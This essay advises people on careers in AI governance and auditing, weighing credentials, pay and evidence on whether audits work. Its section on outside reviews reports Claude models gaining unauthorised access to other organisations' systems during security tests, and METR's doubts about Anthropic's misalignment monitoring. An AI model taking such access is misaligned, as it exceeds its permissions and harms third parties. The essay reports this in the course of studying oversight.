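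Team-NB, the association of notified bodies that assess medical devices, warns of a shortage. It says designation under the AI Act may not begin until early 2027, and it predicts bottlenecks as the August 2028 deadline approaches. Its members benefit from simpler designation rules, and the transitional arrangement for bodies already designated under product law should ease the problem. But a body cannot train a competent assessor in a few weeks, so the warning is credible, and it is probably the best news here for experienced device engineers.

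But in a survey of more than 1,800 privacy professionals, ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors and security staff, found that the median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five in a year. Half the respondents expected a budget cut, and 22% expected an increase. The people who answered may differ from year to year, so the real fall could be smaller, and ISACA has training to sell too. Still, many companies give AI governance to their privacy team, and a shrinking team may get the extra work without extra colleagues.

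The EU's postponement gave providers of hiring and credit systems 16 more months, and a company with a tight budget can use that time to put off recruiting compliance staff. Nearly 600 specialists chose the main risks to digital governance for IAPP's *Navigate* (2026), and their top ten included politicians giving governance lower priority.

AI is also taking over some of the drafting. KPMG's *Reimagining controls assurance with AI* (2026) describes agents that record a client's controls and draft a test plan for a person to review. Gaetano's *Cherry Hill Advisory debuts AI agent-led EQAs* (2026) reports that in September the firm began selling external quality assessments by a team made up mainly of AI agents. Both firms are advertising their own services, and the change has been slow in privacy teams. Among ISACA's respondents, 13% used AI in their work and another 38% planned to within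 a year. Even so, a career spent filling in templates looks risky. It is harder to automate persuading a product team to delay a release or noticing that a test measured the wrong thing, and someone must still sign the work and take responsibility for it.

On balance, there is a good deal of work but fewer new posts than the surveys suggest, and most of the new posts seem to be for people with several years' experience in another field.

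### What the credentials prove

| Credential | Exam or course price in 2025 | Prerequisites | Content | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPP AIGP | $799, or $649 for members | None | AI basics, laws and frameworks, governing development and use | That the holder has ever classified or tested a system |
| ISACA AAIA | $599, or $459 for members | An audit qualification such as CISA or CPA | AI governance and risk, AI operations, audit techniques | That the holder can evaluate a model |
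| ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor | Roughly $1,000 to $3,000, depending on the provider | Often none for the course; audit experience for the full title | Planning, leading and reporting a management system audit | That a certification body may use the holder as an auditor |

The AIGP suits a lawyer or manager who needs the vocabulary of AI governance. The AAIA builds on qualifications such as CISA, ISACA's certificate for IT auditors, so it makes little sense for anyone who does not already audit. Lead auditor courses vary in quality, and passing one does not replace the work experience and audit days that ISO/IEC 42006 requires.

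Evidence that these credentials affect pay is weak. IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025–26* (Kanthasamy and Jones, 2025) reports that AIGP holders earn 26% more than people with no certificate. The figure comes from a survey of more than 1,600 people in March and April 2025, at least 77% of whom held an IAPP certificate. The comparison group is therefore small, and certificate holders may be more senior or live in countries with higher pay. The report does not claim that the certificate causes the difference.

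The same caution applies to its finding on combined roles. Median pay was $169,700 for people who worked on both privacy and AI governance, $151,800 for AI governance alone and $123,000 for privacy alone. Technical AI governance staff in the technology sector had a median of $221,000. The median across all roles was $190,000 in North America and $112,000 in Europe.

Anthropic's vacancy lists the AIGP under preferred qualifications, only as an example of a useful certificate. A certificate might get an application past a recruiter who searches for keywords. It costs little compared with these salaries, and an employer's offer to pay for one is worth accepting, but getting practice should come first.

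### Getting practice

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers it expects to do the most good, lists third-party auditing and evaluation among six kinds of AI governance work. In its career review, written around 2023, it said that few such jobs existed but that the path could become highly valuable if regulation required audits. Jobs have since opened up because developers let outside teams evaluate their systems, mostly without being legally required to.

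The general advice from 80,000 Hours still holds. People early in their careers should build skills, contacts and a record that several employers would value, rather than aim at one ideal job. They can test their fit through internships, temporary posts or a small independent project. 80,000 Hours suggests spending about a month on such a project, and not much longer without funding or encouraging feedback. It also sees a need for people who can manage relations between companies and governments, which is an opening for those who do not write code.

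The most common mistake is probably to collect certificates without working on a real system. An applicant with three certificates but no example of a difficult decision has little to discuss at interview. Others apply only to the famous AI companies, where competition is fiercest, and overlook the insurer or hospital group that has to bring forty AI tools into compliance by next year. Some memorise one law, which is risky because the EU has just changed its dates and may change its product rules again. A well-paid post can also give its holder no say over what the company releases, so candidates should check this before accepting.

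### A privacy lawyer

A lawyer with six years in data protection at a retailer could sensibly aim to become an AI compliance manager at a company that sells hiring or credit software. The lawyer already knows impact assessments and regulators, but probably cannot judge whether a test result is meaningful. In ISACA's survey, technical expertise was the most common skills gap among privacy staff.

From January to March, the lawyer could offer to list the retailer's AI systems and classify each under the Act. From April to June, the lawyer could sit with a data scientist through one complete test of a system and learn enough statistics to question the sample size. If the retailer pays, the lawyer could also take the AIGP in the first half of the year, then start applying for jobs in the summer.

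The work sample should be a file of about eight pages on an invented CV-ranking tool. The candidate would classify the tool, set a threshold for unequal shortlisting before showing any results, and use the last page to explain whether to release a version that misses the threshold. An employer learns more from that explanation than from the rest of the file.

The rules for hiring and credit begin to apply in 12 months, but providers need finished tests and documents before then, so the best time to be hired is before the autumn of 2027. Providers that rely on the exemption for models already on sale will need staff less urgently. The lawyer's skills would also fit a frontier developer. In 2026 Anthropic advertised for a lawyer to advise on the AI Act and deal with regulators. Its *Privacy Governance Lead* role, a senior post in Dublin, was closer to the lawyer's present work.

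### A machine-learning engineer

An engineer who has spent four years building recommendation systems could aim for a research engineering post at an independent evaluator. None of the three credentials would help much on this route.

The engineer should spend January on one evaluation of an openly available model. The evaluation could test one of the developer's claims, such as that the model refuses to help break into computer networks. The engineer writes down in advance what result would count against the claim, then tests the model both on its own and inside software that lets it use tools. The work sample is the code plus a short report that covers the failed attempts and what the test could not detect. AI can now write most of the code, so readers will judge the design and the reasoning.

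The engineer can spend February and March getting criticism from people in the field and applying. If the feedback is good, a natural second project would be detecting when models behave differently under test. If nobody is interested by the summer, the engineer can apply for testing jobs at providers of biometric or hiring systems, where the same skills are useful and fewer applicants have them.

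The EU deadlines hardly affect the first choice. The White House accord's deadline for hiring auditors comes too soon for a newcomer, but the auditors may need more staff in 2027. That work may be short-term, like the current pilots at OpenAI, so the engineer should ask who pays the salary when a contract ends. The firm date of December 2027 helps the fallback.

### A medical-device quality engineer

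A quality engineer with ten years at a maker of X-ray equipment has the strongest position of the three, at least in Europe. The natural role to aim for is assessor of AI medical devices at a notified body. The engineer already knows technical files, audits and corrective action, but has yet to learn how models fail, for example when a hospital changes its scanner and accuracy drops without anyone noticing.

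The engineer's first step is to move onto an AI product at their current employer, because assessors need experience that a course cannot give. In the spring, the engineer could work with the developers on how they split their data and choose test hospitals, and learn to rerun their tests. By summer, the engineer could reasonably approach notified bodies, which need time to train new assessors. A lead auditor course might help later if the notified body also certifies management systems.

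As a work sample for employers, the engineer could write a gap analysis for an invented program that flags fractures on X-rays. The engineer would compare an ordinary medical-device file with the AI Act's requirements, mark what the file already covers, and list the questions an assessor should ask the manufacturer. The engineer should also judge whether one doubtful piece of evidence is acceptable, such as test images that all come from two hospitals.

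AI in medical devices must comply with the Act in 20 months, and manufacturers will need their assessments before then. Demand for assessors will probably peak between late 2027 and the summer of 2028. But the Commission has not yet decided how far product law can replace the Act's requirements. An engineer who can judge whether a model works on patients will be useful whatever it decides. Learning only the Act's forms is riskier, because some of them may be dropped.

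## Whether these roles make AI safer

Nobody appears to have run a trial of AI audits, so there is no figure for how much harm they prevent. The best evidence comes from audits of polluting plants and supplier factories. The evidence from AI itself consists of three years of experience with a hiring law in New York City and a handful of outside reviews of frontier developers.

### The case for and the case against

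Supporters of these roles argue that few companies look for faults in a product that is about to ship, and that a legal duty or a scheduled audit makes someone run the tests and a named manager accept the results. The records also help regulators who investigate later. If a company wrote that recruiters could override its system's ranking of candidates when they could not, the regulator can act on that false statement, which is easier to prove than general carelessness. Enforcing stricter rules, if they come, will also take people who know how to examine AI systems. Supporters argue that people learn this by doing it, so even mediocre audits now train staff for better ones later.

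Critics reply that compliance jobs reward people for producing complete files. Customers and officials who see a certificate may stop asking questions, so a bad audit can be worse than none. Engineers who could have built better safeguards spend their time describing the existing ones. SPERI, a research institute at the University of Sheffield, made a similar case about audits of global supply chains. After 25 interviews with auditors, executives, suppliers and campaigners between 2012 and 2014, its researchers concluded that audits were ineffective at detecting, reporting or correcting abuses, and that the system worked for corporations but failed workers. Interviews like these can explain how audits fail, but they can't measure how often it happens.

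Supporters and critics mostly disagree about incentives. An audit can make AI safer if the auditor benefits from telling the truth and someone with power acts on the findings.

### When the audited company pays

The strongest evidence on auditors' incentives comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire auditors who visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution and report to the state regulator. Several rules were meant to keep these audits honest. Auditors needed a new certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their certification for false reports.

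*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how well this worked. The researchers randomly moved about half of the 473 eligible plants in two regions to a different system for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Plants in the ordinary market paid about 24,000, less than a proper audit of most plants would have cost. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these checks earned more.

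Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Pollution at the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants improved most. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

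The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. The trial also took place under a regulator that punished offenders. In the year before it began, about one plant in ten had lost its water or electricity supply as a penalty.

AI assessors have almost the same conflict of interest, because a provider pays its notified body and a company seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate pays its certifier. The ISO rules on auditors' training and impartiality resemble the safeguards that failed in Gujarat, although accreditation bodies check certifiers more closely than Gujarat's regulator checked its auditors.

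The remedy is harder to copy. A second engineer can sample the same chimney ten days later and expect a similar number. A similar check would work for the applicant-ranking tool, because a second tester could rerun a random fifth of the bias tests on the same data. But there is no agreed measure of how likely a frontier model is to deceive its developer. Two honest assessors may disagree, and a repeat test cannot easily show whether the first report was false or the assessors used different methods. The White House accord is also voluntary and gives no official the power to punish a company for what an auditor finds.

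A much larger study of factory audits, *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. It analysed nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers against codes of conduct. According to its video abstract, audits found fewer violations when the supplier paid for them instead of the buyer, and also when the audit team had visited that supplier before. Teams with less experience or training also found fewer, as did all-male teams.

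These auditors were not randomly assigned, so suppliers that pay for their own audits may simply be better run. The Gujarat result makes that less likely to be the full explanation. The finding on training is encouraging for people who plan to become skilled at this work. The finding on repeat visits raises a concern about the evaluators now working inside frontier developers, who learn things about the company that an outsider would miss but also get to know the people they are judging.

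SPERI's conclusion that audits do not work is probably too broad. Hugill, Short and Toffel's *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (2016) identified several conditions under which codes and monitoring were more likely to coincide with real improvements for workers.

### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144 has applied to hiring and promotion software in New York City since July 2023. An employer that relies heavily on such software must hire an independent auditor every year to compare selection rates by sex and race. It must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law sets no minimum result, so an employer can comply even if the audit finds large disparities.

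*Null Compliance* (2024) describes the first months. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched for the documents of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such software, and employers decide for themselves whether a tool influences their decisions enough for the law to apply. Outsiders cannot check that judgement, so the researchers could not determine how many employers failed to comply.

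The published results looked suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios (the measure that came to 0.65 for the applicant-ranking tool) were below 0.8. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, and an employer's lawyers may prefer that risk to publishing evidence for a discrimination suit. Selective publication is consistent with everything the researchers found, but they could not prove that it explains the good results.

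Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department responsible for the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had examined 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one test caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

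The department blamed limited resources and said it had no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violations beyond those reported in complaints. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells bias audits, and DLA Piper advises employers on the law, so both gain if employers expect stricter enforcement. Still, the department now has a new commissioner, more staff and a bigger budget. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the commissioner's early priorities, so the Comptroller's findings may already be out of date.

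New York is the best AI example for critics of box-ticking, but it also supports the argument for keeping records. The department got its 32 companies from lists that Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had published, and the Comptroller's staff could find 17 potential problems because employers had posted their audits. The main failure was that the officials who read those audits missed most of the problems in them.

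The EU's AI Act avoids some of New York's mistakes, since a provider that considers its listed system harmless must document why and register it. But the full test file stays private, so much will depend on whether the authorities have people who can read it critically. A candidate with technical skills may have more influence over safety by working for a regulator, despite the lower salary, than by taking another job writing the files.

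### What outside reviewers have achieved at Anthropic

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the company's safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

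METR's agreement with Anthropic is less reassuring than it sounds, because it was based on limited capabilities and so becomes weaker with each better model. The review was also fairly light, since the reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but readers would never see a review that a company had blocked.

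METR later had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. A company has little reason to volunteer such a finding. Reviews can also change what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of an earlier risk report in the ways METR's updated review anticipated.

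Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the best example of outside review making a company search harder for problems. In July, Anthropic had disclosed three cases, found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic's staff noticed a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

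Anthropic's staff, not METR, discovered the fourth incident, but they might have missed it if they had not been preparing records for an outsider. This is only one case, and the account comes from the company itself. All four incidents also happened in tests built by the same evaluation partner, so safety testing can create its own dangers.

The White House accord could lead to reviews of this quality or to much weaker ones. Avani Desai's *Schellman CEO* (2026), a commentary in Fortune, points out that the accord does not define who may assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai's criticism is correct, although she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits. She recommends accreditation where appropriate, but that seems insufficient because the auditors who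 falsified readings in Gujarat also had official certification.

There is little evidence on whether this work draws capable people away from better uses of their time. The answer probably depends on the person. A device engineer who becomes an assessor is unlikely to have done alignment research otherwise, but a machine-learning researcher who could design better monitoring gives up more by taking a job that is mainly documentation.

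### Influencing the standards

Someone who finds the rules too weak can try to improve them by joining a standards committee. But Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained about the committee that writes Europe's AI standards to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominate the committee's work and that the public cannot find out whom the experts work for.

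In its reply to the inquiry, the European Commission described standard-setting as a private activity based on consensus. Seven of its officials observe the committee but do not draft the standards. The Commission checks whether a finished standard fits the law and otherwise leaves the technical content to the committee. It had earlier told the campaigners that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to make the process more transparent. Her requests are not legally binding.

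The Commission's reply is unintentionally a good argument for taking part in standards work. If officials leave the technical content alone, the experts who attend and draft well decide what "appropriate" testing means in practice. A sentence in a harmonised standard can affect every provider that follows it, while a compliance manager affects one company. But the work takes years, other committee members can weaken a proposal because decisions require consensus, and experts whose employers pay for their time may find it hard to argue for costly requirements. Standards work therefore looks most useful for people who have tested real systems and whose employers will let them disagree with them in committee. The best openings are in the standards still in draft, since EN 18286 on quality management is already finished.

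### Five questions for an employer

A candidate can learn a good deal about a job by asking the following questions, preferably of someone who already does the work:

- Who chooses and pays the assessor? In Gujarat, reports became more truthful when plants could no longer pick their auditors or set their fees. A board committee or a customer is a better client than the head of the product under review. The fee should also cover the tests.
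- What can the assessor inspect? METR's October review relied on a report that Anthropic had written, while the fourth security incident came to light in raw transcripts. A good answer includes original records and lets the assessor choose the sample.
- Who reads the findings? New York's officials found one problem where the Comptroller's staff found 17. The candidate should ask who reads the reports, whether they understand the tests and what they did about the last bad result.
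- Can a finding delay a release? Gujarat's plants had a regulator to fear, whereas New York's law allows any result. The best evidence is a release that the company actually held back. If nobody can name one, the candidate should ask who would have the authority.
- May assessors publish, and may staff speak to them freely? Some New York employers paid for audits and kept them private, and Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review. It is also sensible to get the rules on talking to assessors in writing.

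### Two invented offers

Suppose a candidate has two job offers. A frontier developer would pay €210,000 a year for someone to manage its outside assessments, and a company that sells credit-scoring software would pay €95,000 for a compliance manager. The candidate asks both employers the same questions.

| Question | Frontier developer | Credit-scoring company |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays? | The head of product, who renews the contract every quarter | The board's risk committee, for a fixed two-year fee |
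| What can the assessor inspect? | Summaries that the company prepares | Past loan applications, sampled by the assessor |
| Who reads the findings? | The new manager and the communications team | The risk committee and the banks that buy the software |
| Can a finding delay a release? | Nobody remembers one that did | Yes; one held back an update for six weeks last year |
| May assessors publish? | Only with the company's approval | No, but the banks get the full report |

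The credit-scoring job is better on the first four questions but weak on publication, because loan applicants will never see the results. The banks will see them, though, and can take their business elsewhere. A careful person in this job could prevent unfair refusals of credit within the first year.

The frontier developer's models could do far more damage, so the same influence there could prevent more harm, but the job as described offers very little. Before deciding, the candidate could ask that a board committee appoint the assessors and that the assessors be able to send it their findings directly, without going through the product or communications teams. If the developer agrees in writing, its offer may well be the better one for safety, even with the limits on publication. If it refuses, the candidate should take the credit-scoring job or acknowledge that they are choosing the developer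 for the money.
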